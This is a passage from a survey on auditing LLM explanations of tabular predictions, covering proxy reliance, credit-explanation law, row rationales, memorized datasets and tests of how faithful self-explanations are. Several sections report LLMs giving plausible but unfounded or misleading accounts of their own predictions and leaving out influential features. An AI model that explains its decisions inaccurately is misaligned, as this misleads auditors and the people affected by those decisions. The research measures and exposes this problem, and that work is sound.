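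Wu and Xiao then subtracted the reference's reliance from the LLM's and calculated a 95% interval for the difference. The verdict is excess if the whole interval is above zero and a shortfall if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the verdict is "no resolved difference", which can happen because the LLM weighs the proxies about right or because there are too few pairs to tell.

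When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but all four LLMs relied on them heavily: Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 21 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 24, Qwen3.7-max by 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra by 29. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. A slope of 1 would mean that an LLM adjusted its reliance as much as the regression did. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so they barely adjusted. GPT's slope was 0.28 when Wu and Xiao ran it twice and averaged the answers.

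A counterfactual test needs a reference because similar levels of reliance can be excessive in one case and appropriate in another. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless, so nearly all of it was excess. Its reliance was 21 points when the regression's was 23, which is about right.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In one condition, the LLMs' reliance differed by 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by only about two. Part of the excess reliance came from how the prompt displayed the values. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The information was identical, but Qwen's reliance was 26.8 points with the levels and 10.1 with the codes. The other three LLMs also relied more on the proxies when the bands were labelled as levels, though for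 DeepSeek the difference could be chance.

Wu and Xiao also used real hospital records, asking Sonnet to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. Replacing the patient's type of insurance and source of admission with values typical of another racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, and they found no resolved difference. But Sonnet could overreact to insurance. When they made Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, predictive enough to warrant a 10.4-point change, switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid changed Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points.

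These results matter most for audits of LLMs that make predictions. A classifier trained on thousands of rows sets its weights from the data, much as the regression does, so it is less likely to make this mistake. The simulation also gave the regression an advantage that no real audit has, because the true rule was linear and the regression assumed a linear rule. Warranted reliance is only a statistical standard, so an LLM could match the reference exactly while using a proxy that the law forbids. Wu and Xiao leave questions of law and fairness open.

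### What the law requires an explanation to show

In the United States, the main law on lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, prohibits discrimination on the basis of sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through a set of rules called Regulation B. A lender may not add points to an applicant's score for being married. Age is also protected, but a statistically sound scoring system may use it if the system does not penalize applicants aged 62 or over for their age.

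The rules on proxies changed in 2026. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the act does not authorize such claims. The National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and reports a pending federal lawsuit to overturn the rule. Suppose a lender's model rewards applicants for living in a household with two incomes, which favors married people. Under the new rule, the unequal effect alone is no longer a violation, but deliberately using that column as a substitute for marital status still would be. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking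 for proxy discrimination. It also advises them to keep analyzing unequal effects, because the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on them.

Regulation B also requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if an applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. In the terms used here, the explanation must be faithful but need not be plausible. If an LLM replaced an odd but true reason with a more sensible one, the notice would be unlawful.

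In the European Union, the leading case is C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides'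 interests.

The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

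Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date before the EU amended the act in July 2026. The amendments, published in the EU's EUR-Lex database, postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is not among the provisions they list. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that dates the amendments do not address stay the same.

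In practice the right may be hard to use before the end of 2027. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it doesn't yet operate a high-risk system. The act also exempts high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, that exemption also covers Article 86.

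None of these rules requires an explanation to show that a feature causes the outcome. A lender can comply with all of them by accurately describing a model that relies on a spurious reason.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Someone still has to judge whether a reason makes sense, and the answer may depend on who is judging. In the career break example, a recruiter may consider the break a sensible reason to rank an applicant lower, since skills can fade. The applicant may know that she spent the time caring for a baby and took a course in the evenings, neither of which is in the table. They can disagree about whether the model's decision was reasonable even if they agree about what it did.

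Domain experts are the best people to notice when a reason contradicts what is known about a subject. A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma, for example, can explain a pattern that would confuse an outsider. But experts can also defer to a machine. Qu and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists began to doubt themselves when they did not understand or agree with a system's explanations.

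Affected people know facts about their own cases that no expert has. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people need explanations to detect errors and challenge unfair decisions. A divorced applicant may see at once that the lender still lists her as married. It is much harder for her to notice a proxy, because one person's record can't show how a model treats a group.

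An LLM can judge thousands of reasons cheaply, but it may only reproduce common opinion. Qu and colleagues asked BART, a small language model, how positive or negative 600 words would be in product reviews. Its ratings had a 0.91 correlation with ordinary people's. The model is therefore useful for predicting which reasons will puzzle readers, but it also makes the same mistakes as people, such as rating "fit" as a positive word. A newer LLM that could read the reviews might do better, but in an audit the LLM often gets little more than a column name.

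A column's name can greatly affect how much an LLM relies on it. Wu and Xiao gave the same useless proxy values either medical names or social ones, such as "community health index". Without labelled examples, the social names reduced Sonnet's reliance on the values by 20.7 points and GPT's by 15.2. Some of this was sensible, since a high health index suggests that a patient needs less help, but the values' predictive power was the same under either name. An auditor who asks an LLM whether a reason is reasonable could repeat the question with the column renamed.

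Judgement is a poor way to find the other faults. An auditor needs new data to learn whether a pattern holds only in this dataset. They usually need the protected attribute itself to find a proxy, and an organization may have avoided collecting it. The new Article 4a of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows organizations to process sensitive data such as race where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include deleting the data afterwards.

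Whether to allow a known proxy is a value judgment, and software can at least make that judgment visible. In Criado and colleagues' system, a user who thinks fitness tests are fair for firefighters has to enter this as an exception, which the final report lists next to the violations. An applicant or regulator who disagrees can then see which assumption to challenge.

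## Explanations written for the rows of a dataset

Before anyone trains a model, an LLM can help an auditor find the reasons they have decided to reject. The auditor asks it why each row might have its label, then reads these row rationales, counts how often each reason appears, and picks out any that shouldn't matter. For instance, if many rationales for an income table mentioned people's survey weights, the auditor would want to know why that column was related to the label.

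### One row and its rationale

Suppose a row of Adult describes a 42-year-old husband with a high-school diploma who works 45 hours a week in a craft or repair job. His label is "over $50,000". An LLM that also has statistics about the dataset might write this invented rationale:

> He is 42 and works 45 hours a week in a skilled trade. In this dataset, 85% of high earners are married, compared with 34% of the others. Married men tend to be more settled in their careers, and his experience has brought him better pay. These advantages outweigh his lack of a degree.

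The statements come from different places, although the text runs them together:

| Statement | Where it comes from | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| He is 42 and works 45 hours a week in a skilled trade | The row | Reading the row |
| 85% of high earners are married, against 34% of the others | Dataset statistics | Counting rows |
| Married men tend to be more settled in their careers | The LLM's general knowledge | Research from outside the table |
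| His years of experience have brought him better pay | The LLM's general knowledge | Nothing in Adult, which has no column for experience |
| These advantages outweigh his lack of a degree | The LLM's own judgement | A regression, which estimates average weights |

The two percentages are the real figures for people with a civilian spouse in Adult's training rows, but they are easy to misread. Only 44.7% of these married people have high incomes, not 85%.

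The rationale also leaves out what may be the actual reason: his wife's pay, if the label records a couple's joint income.

### Supplying the evidence

Liang and colleagues developed Tri-Level Rationale Distillation to train small LLMs rather than to audit data, but its first stage produces row rationales on a large scale. A large LLM, the teacher, writes a rationale for each training row. A smaller LLM, the student, then learns to produce both a rationale and a label from the row alone, so its rationales are self-explanations.

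For each numeric column, the teacher receives the mean, standard deviation, quartiles, minimum and maximum among the rows with each label. For each categorical column, it receives the frequency of every value among those rows. It also receives sixteen similar rows. The search for these starts with rows that match on every categorical column, and relaxes this condition if there are too few. It then ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their numeric columns:

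$$\text{sim}(x_i, x_q) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_q}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_q\rVert}$$

where *v*ᵢ and *v*_q hold the numeric values of a candidate and of the row in question, each measured in standard deviations from the column's mean. This formula compares the directions of the two lists of numbers and ignores their size. If age and hours were the only numeric columns, a person slightly above average on both could have a similarity of 1 with a person far above average on both. Because the sixteen rows come evenly from the different labels, an LLM can't learn from them how common a label is among similar people.

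The teacher writes in a fixed order. It first discusses the row using common sense and knowledge of the subject, without citing any statistics. Next it compares the row's values with the statistics and must quote the numbers. Then it lists the patterns the row shares with the similar rows and the important ways it differs from them. Finally, it resolves any conflicts. This order helps an auditor because it separates general knowledge from evidence about the dataset, whereas the invented rationale above did not separate them.

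A statement with correct numbers can still be a poor reason. One trained student explained why an applicant in a dataset of loans from the lender Home Credit was likely to default. One of the reasons it gave was a flag for a certain document, present for 77.8% of the people who defaulted and 70.4% of those who didn't. Liang and colleagues present this as a counterintuitive pattern that the data support. But these percentages imply that about 8.8% of applicants with the flag defaulted, only slightly more than the rate of about 8.1% among all applicants.

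### What the developers measured

Liang and colleagues checked the students' explanations on 100 rows from each of four datasets. They ran each row six times with slightly different settings to see whether the prediction changed. They also removed the conclusion from each explanation and asked another LLM, GPT-5.5, to infer the prediction from the rest. On Adult, it succeeded for 97 to 100% of the rows, depending on the student. Only 2 of more than 13,000 numbers cited for Adult were wrong, and the training data supported the claims about similar rows in at least 96% of cases.

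Five people with postgraduate backgrounds in computer science also rated how understandable, useful and well structured the explanations were. On the Adult dataset, the method's explanations scored 4.3, 4.4 and 4.8 out of 5, while those from the same student model without training scored 3.7, 3.0 and 3.2.

None of these measures would detect a spurious reason. For example, an explanation based on survey weights could accompany a stable prediction, imply the right label, include correct statistics and read well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may write plausible but unsupported justifications and that the student may learn them.

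Better predictions are some evidence that the rationales contain useful information. On Adult, the F1 score of one student, Qwen3-8B, was 57.9 before training, 61.4 after training on rationales written without the extra evidence or fixed order, and 65.7 with the full method. But when the teacher had the extra evidence and could write freely, the score was only 53.1. These students also learned from the true labels, and the reported comparisons don't include a student trained on labels alone, so it is hard to tell how much the rationales contributed.

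Shi, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification*, used much shorter explanations. They gave GPT-3.5 100 labelled rows from each of four datasets, including Adult, and asked it for the five words in each row that mattered most for the label. They then scored each feature *w* by how often GPT-3.5 had chosen it:

$$g(w) = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[w \in e_i]$$

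where *M* is the number of rows (100), *n* is the number of words per explanation (5), and the term after the sum is 1 if *w* is in the explanation *e*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. If GPT-3.5 chose marital status in 80 rows, its score would be 80/500, or 0.16.

Shi and colleagues used the highest-scoring features to find suitable examples for each new case. They put four of these examples, with their explanations, into the prompt of a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, so that it learned from the prompt without further training. They report an average accuracy gain of 5.31%. They describe the chosen features as causally meaningful, but their experiments measured only predictive performance and cost.

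An auditor could use the same score to list recurring reasons. However, the score measures how often an LLM chooses a feature, and the LLM may choose marital status because people generally associate marriage with income.

### Justifying a label already given

An LLM that is given the label can justify it without detecting any pattern in the data. If the 42-year-old's label were "$50,000 or less", the LLM could just as easily write that his high-school diploma and manual job limit his pay. Reading more rationales does not solve this problem, because a common belief about income will appear in the rationales for many rows, just as a real pattern would.

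How much a recurring reason tells an auditor depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{LLM cites marriage} \mid \text{marriage predicts the label})}{\Pr(\text{LLM cites marriage} \mid \text{marriage does not predict the label})}$$

If the LLM would cite marriage in 70% of rationales whether or not marriage is related to the label, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the citations are no evidence of a pattern. An auditor can estimate how often the LLM would cite marriage if it were unrelated to the label by shuffling the labels among the rows, which breaks any real link between features and label, and asking for new rationales. If marriage appeared in 70 of 100 rationales with the real labels and 65 of 100 with the shuffled ones, nearly all the citations would reflect the LLM's prior associations.

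Liang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving the teacher the label at the start of the instructions and not emphasizing it afterwards. They also discarded rationales that ended in a different label, which makes sense for training a student. An auditor should keep these rationales, because a label that an LLM can't justify may be an error. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, found film reviews with apparently wrong labels by looking for such conflicts, although their LLMs were explaining another model's predictions.

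### A plausible story about scrambled names

*From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) tests how much an LLM's explanations depend on column names. The system first fits an ordinary model, then shows an LLM the training rows with the largest errors. The LLM suggests what the model is missing, then writes a formula to correct it and an explanation in words. Because the LLM also sees the model's errors, its explanations are not purely rationales for individual rows. But it sees the true outcomes too, so it could be justifying them, as it could when writing row rationales.

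The main test used data on making proteins in a test tube. The task was to predict the yield from the concentrations of the ingredients. The table below gives R², the share of the variation in yield that a model accounts for. A model that always predicted the average would score about 0.

| Condition | Ordinary model | With the LLM's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Real column names | 0.412 | 0.648 |
| Meaningless names, such as "feat_0" | 0.412 | 0.571 |
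| Real names assigned to the wrong columns | 0.412 | 0.487 |
| Real names, yields shuffled among rows | −0.011 | 0.008 |

When the columns had their real names, the LLM explained that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, reinforce each other and that the effect of a third, folinic acid, levels off. This agrees with published biochemistry. Rezaei and Krishnan then assigned the names to the wrong columns and ran the system five times. In three runs, the explanation contradicted what the columns contained. One of these explanations repeated the original claims about NAD, spermidine and folinic acid, although the columns with those names now held folinic acid, a buffer called HEPES, and NAD.

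The formulas still improved the predictions somewhat, so an LLM can find a useful pattern and explain it incorrectly. Wrong names were also worse than meaningless ones, which suggests that the names misled the LLM about the pattern as well as its meaning.

Other results show that LLMs can find real patterns in rows. Rezaei and Krishnan generated data from their own formula and gave its six columns meaningless names. The LLM's corrections raised R² from 0.370 to 0.914. Across this task and a related classification task, all eight corrections it kept contained both hidden nonlinear terms, and none used the irrelevant column. Each task had only two runs, but the LLM could not have relied on column names or memory of the dataset.

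With shuffled yields, the LLM still wrote explanations, including two in the same run that contradicted each other about how two ingredients interact. Their formulas hardly improved the predictions, which showed that the explanations were unfounded, but a row rationale usually has no formula to test. Instructions that allowed the LLM to decline if it found no structure also helped. With them, it declined in four of five runs on the shuffled yields and in none on the real ones.

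Rezaei and Krishnan also had two people rate 230 of the system's formulas and explanations: 100 for the Adult dataset, 100 for a survey of school pupils and 30 for a dataset of animals. The raters were not experts in these subjects and did not know which method had produced each item. They gave average ratings of 4.1 for readability and 3.6 for plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5. Three LLM judges gave similar scores. These ratings do not measure whether the explanations were true.

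In a separate test, the same raters flagged 80 of 100 explanations from the scrambled protein data as inconsistent with the true columns, while the LLM judges flagged between 55 and 69. This result is encouraging, but raters can make this comparison only if they know what the columns really contain. An auditor of the Adult dataset who assumes "income" means a person's own pay could read a fluent explanation of a misnamed column and have nothing to compare it with.

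### Tables the LLM has seen before

Famous datasets cause another problem, because an LLM may have learned facts about them that are not in its prompt. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Both could reproduce Adult's column names, possible values and distributions. Given the beginning of the file, they could continue it word for word, but there was no evidence that they had memorized rows from the rest of it. An LLM might therefore give a correct statistic about Adult even if its prompt contained no statistics.

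Much of the LLMs' performance came from general knowledge rather than memorized rows. GPT-4 classified 81% of Adult cases correctly from the original table. When Bordt and colleagues replaced the column names and categories with codes and rescaled the numbers, its accuracy fell to 63%, worse than always predicting the more common label. On a version of ACSIncome based on a 2022 survey, which the models showed no sign of having memorized, accuracy fell from about 78% with the original names to below 60% without them. A private table may therefore avoid the problem of memorized rows, but an LLM can still explain the table's labels from what the column names suggest.

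More recent tests find signs of familiarity with a dataset that tests for memorized rows miss. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked LLMs to choose each missing value from five options. On Adult, all six models with listed results did significantly better than chance, although none of the models tested could reproduce a row. This is weak evidence that a model has seen Adult, because general knowledge is enough to guess some values, such as the sex of a husband. Silvestri and colleagues also compared the models with guesses based on column statistics, and they treat beating those guesses as stronger evidence. They caution that a negative result never proves that a dataset is new to a model.

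*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a simpler test, which withholds every row with a particular label and then scores predictions on those rows. Ordinary classifiers score zero because they can't predict a label they have never seen. The LLM recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the classic iris and breast cancer datasets. General knowledge could explain part of that result too, since an LLM has learned from other text that tumours can be benign or malignant.

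LLMs sometimes identify a dataset by name in their answers. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) showed two LLMs samples of 20 rows and asked whether each was real or synthetic. Llama 3.1 8B identified the data as UCI Adult in about 12% of its 287 answers on that dataset. This did not help it with the task. It called 98.3% of the samples real and was right only 51.9% of the time.

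Explicit signs that a model recognizes a dataset can also be very rare. Mayne and colleagues searched more than 145,000 self-explanations for signs that a model knew it was being tested. They found four in which Gemini 3 Pro noticed that questions about diabetes came from a well-known dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that a dataset is unfamiliar to a model just because no explanation names it.

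### When to count instead

Row rationales are most useful for finding things that look wrong to someone who understands the words in a table. In the study by Slokom and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 50 of its Adult samples correctly, mainly by noticing that the education categories did not match the education numbers. Some synthetic rows also described people as both "never married" and "husband". An auditor can confirm such findings by counting how often each pair of values occurs in the whole table instead of in 20 rows. With those counts, it doesn't matter whether Gemini worked out the correct education codes from the sample or remembered them from Adult.

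Counts are also better for deciding whether a recurring reason is a pattern in the data. The annotator instructions for *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark of explanations for tables, use a few rows from the 1994 census and give two rules as examples of acceptable explanations. One is that people who never married generally earn $50,000 or less, which is true of 95.4% of them in Adult's training rows. The other is that having only a high-school diploma generally ensures an income above $50,000. This may fit the few rows in the example, but it is true of only 16.0% of people with that level of education in the full table.

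Counts can be correct and still mislead when they cover only one column at a time. In the earlier invented example of 200 people, age explained the whole income gap between married and unmarried people. Statistics of the kind that Liang and colleagues supply would show that 68% of the people with high incomes were married, against 44% of the others. A rationale could quote both figures correctly and still wrongly give marriage as a reason for every married high earner's income. A count within each age group, or a regression that included age, would reveal the mistake.

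An auditor would not learn from a count or a regression that the label might include a spouse's pay, because Adult has no column for it. An LLM that can explain how joint tax returns work might list this possibility if the auditor prompted it for factors other than the columns that could explain the labels. The auditor would then have to check it against the original survey.

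## Explanations LLMs give of their own predictions

A developer can also ask an LLM to make the predictions instead of training a model. If the LLM predicts a high income for a man and adds "because he is married", that reason is a self-explanation. Unlike a row rationale, it comes with a prediction, so an auditor can check it with a counterfactual test.

A self-explanation may still reveal little about the table. If the prompt describes one person and contains no labelled rows, the LLM's reasons can only come from the prompt and the text it learned from in pretraining. In the income task that Mayne and colleagues used, one LLM wrote that marital status "matters in this dataset" because people who never married are less likely to have high incomes. This is true of Adult, but the prompt contained only one person's description and a note that the data came from the 1994 census, so the statement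 is no better evidence about the table than a guess by someone who has read a lot about American incomes.

### Bias from pretraining

*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), an early study of GPT-3.5, shows how much pretraining can contribute. The researchers asked the model, now long out of date, to classify rows from Adult, from a dataset of German bank customers and from COMPAS, which records whether people reoffended within two years.

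Without any labelled examples, GPT-3.5 recognized 84.0% of the men with high incomes in Adult but only 35.7% of the women, a gap of 48.3 percentage points. A small neural network trained on Adult had a gap of 12.3 points. GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for 46.4% of men and 6.5% of women, while the true shares are about 30% and 11%, so the difference between the sexes was about twice as large in its predictions as in the data.

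Liu and colleagues then changed what GPT-3.5 had to work with:

| Condition | Gap in high earners recognized, men minus women |
|---|---|
| No examples | 48.3 points |
| No examples, sex column removed | 27.3 points |
| 50 labelled examples in the prompt | 27.1 points |
| 50 examples with the labels flipped | −3.7 points |
| Further training on the whole training set | 7.1 points |

The result without examples is the best evidence that the bias came from pretraining, because GPT-3.5 had no table to learn it from. However, Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had learned some facts about Adult, so the dataset may have influenced it through the pretraining text. Removing the sex column still left the relationship column as a proxy for sex.

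The results with flipped labels are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues regard the near disappearance of the gap as further evidence of inherent bias. But flipped examples teach a model that men earn less than women, so an error in the examples may have cancelled an error from pretraining. Accuracy for women also fell from 90% to 68%. A small gap can also be meaningless. GPT-3.5 rated about 98% of both male and female German customers as good credit risks, and was right only about half the time.

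These experiments tested predictions, not explanations. Still, if an LLM predicts a low income for a woman because of associations in what people write about women's pay, even a faithful explanation would describe those associations rather than the table. An LLM fine-tuned on the table may have learned its patterns, but training on labels alone doesn't teach it to describe them.

### How to test a self-explanation

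Several current tests build on two earlier methods. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) puts hidden cues into prompts, such as a hint that the user favors one answer, and checks whether the LLM's explanation acknowledges their influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) uses an LLM to list the concepts in a question, changes them one at a time, and compares the effects on the tested model's answers with its explanations.

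Mayne and colleagues argue that newer LLMs increasingly resist such cues, so tests that depend on them are becoming less useful. They also object that changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Their own test used real rows instead. In January 2026, they ran it on 18 then-current LLMs from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets were tables covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and income. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. In the six tables, paired cases differed in at most two features.

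The test has four steps:

1. An LLM reads a description of a case, makes a prediction and explains it. Whether the answer or the explanation comes first varies at random.
2. Another LLM, the predictor, sees the case, the prediction and a similar case. It guesses what the original LLM will predict for the similar case.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation in view.
4. The original LLM makes its prediction for the similar case, which shows whether each guess was right.

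Five different LLMs acted as predictors, and the main results average over them. The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means that the predictors make no errors once they have the explanations, 0 means that the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means that they make the guesses worse.

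### What the explanations added

The gain was positive for all 18 LLMs, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. The gain varied more between datasets, from an average of 6.0% for the driving dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. It was clearly negative for some combinations of LLM and dataset. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the driving dilemmas made predictors less accurate, with a gain of −30.4%.

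The explanations helped partly because the predictors were weak. When an LLM's answer stayed the same, the predictors too often expected it to change. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of such cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Stronger predictors made it less often, and explanations helped them less. By the same formula, explanations removed about 34% of the errors made by Qwen3-32B but only about 23% of those made by Gemini 3 Flash. An auditor who can already predict a model's behavior well should expect a smaller benefit.

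Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from an LLM of another family that had given the same answer:

| Family of the LLM being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
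| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, an LLM's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from a different family did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that LLMs have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the table also shows that explanations from a different family provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so the predictors were mostly using reasoning that several LLMs would have written about the same case.

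The reasons in an explanation can still help predict what the LLM will say about a similar case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman on a low salary would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. For a similar woman with a higher degree who had been at the company for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both LLMs' answers when given each LLM's own explanation, and got both wrong when given the other LLM's explanation.

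This advantage doesn't prove that an LLM can observe its own computation. If GPT-5.2 learned in pretraining that new employees often leave, that association could lead it both to weigh time in the job heavily in its predictions and to mention it in its explanations.

A model can explain its predictions faithfully even when they are often wrong. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, yet on the income task it was right only 48.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Its explanations helped others predict its answers but were a poor guide to who earned over $50,000.

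Two further results can help auditors choose which text to read. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the reasoning the model wrote before answering, which was over five times as long. Across all the LLMs, explanations were more helpful when the LLM expressed high confidence, even though highly confident answers were no more likely to be correct.

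### Misleading explanations in the income task

An average gain can obscure the worst explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between about 6% and 9% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models listed. The definition also includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so the rate doesn't measure exactly how often explanations mislead them.

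A minority of the errors were unavoidable, because LLMs don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues measured this by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that its explanations achieved. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

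They also examined which features had changed when an explanation was highly misleading, using the relative risk:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{highly misleading} \mid \text{feature changed})}{\Pr(\text{highly misleading} \mid \text{feature unchanged})}$$

If 5% of explanations were highly misleading when education stayed the same and 8% when it changed, the relative risk for education would be 1.6.

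In the income task, education had the highest reported risk. The paper's main text gives it as about 1.4, but the figure caption and the appendix both say 1.60, so 1.60 is probably correct. Occupation was 1.29 in the caption and about 1.25 in the text. Sex, race and age were all close to 1.0, so changing them did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely.

Mayne and colleagues infer that the LLMs mostly had trouble explaining how they used relevant features, and were not concealing social bias. This is reasonable, but a relative risk of 1.0 for sex is weak evidence that the LLMs disclose how they use it. If changing a person's sex rarely changes the answer, a predictor who expects no change will usually be right, whatever the explanation contains. In the income task, the features that changed answers most often also tended to have the highest risk. Education may therefore have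 had a high risk partly because there were more changes for the predictors to miss.

In one case that an average could hide, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a never-married white woman who worked full time as an executive manager. In its long explanation, Sonnet treated her occupation as the dominant factor and even discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. Yet it predicted a low income for a divorced Black woman whose other attributes were the same.

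This pair does not show that Sonnet discriminated by race. Race and marital status changed together, so either or both could have caused the new answer, and the answer might also have varied by chance. Pairs of real rows are realistic, but unlike the method of Matton and colleagues, they often can't isolate one feature. To find the cause, an auditor would need to change race alone and marital status alone, and repeat each question several times. The case does show that an explanation can discuss one protected attribute frankly and still omit another.

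### Asking what would change the answer

An auditor can ask the LLM to edit a record so that its own prediction would change, rather than ask it for reasons. The auditor can easily check the answer by submitting the edited record. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that companies might give people similar information about automated decisions.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tried this with seven open-weight LLMs. One task was to predict whether people in 2018 US census data earned over $50,000. Gemma 2 27B's edits always produced the intended prediction. The success rate was 67% for Llama 3.3 70B, 34% for a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

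Those figures come from submitting the edited record in a fresh conversation. When the earlier exchange was kept in the context, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 67% to 99%. That exchange indicated which answer the edit was supposed to produce, so getting that answer was poor evidence that the edit would work on a new applicant's record.

An edit can also change the prediction without being useful. If an LLM turns a part-time clerk into a full-time surgeon, the prediction will almost certainly change, but the clerk learns nothing about how close the original decision was. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper led by Harry Mayne, found a trade-off between edits that change the prediction and edits that are small. By default, LLMs tended to make large edits that trivially changed the prediction. The paper also found that LLMs did not try on their own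 to predict their answer to the edited case, and that telling them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

### When stated reasons did not match

Three other studies give a less favorable picture of self-explanations, each using a different standard of comparison.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, published in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn 20 artificial tasks from examples. Each task gave it 60 labelled points with two coordinates, arranged in patterns such as spirals, circles and checkerboards. It labelled a grid of new points and described its rule in words. The researchers then drew the boundary that the rule implied.

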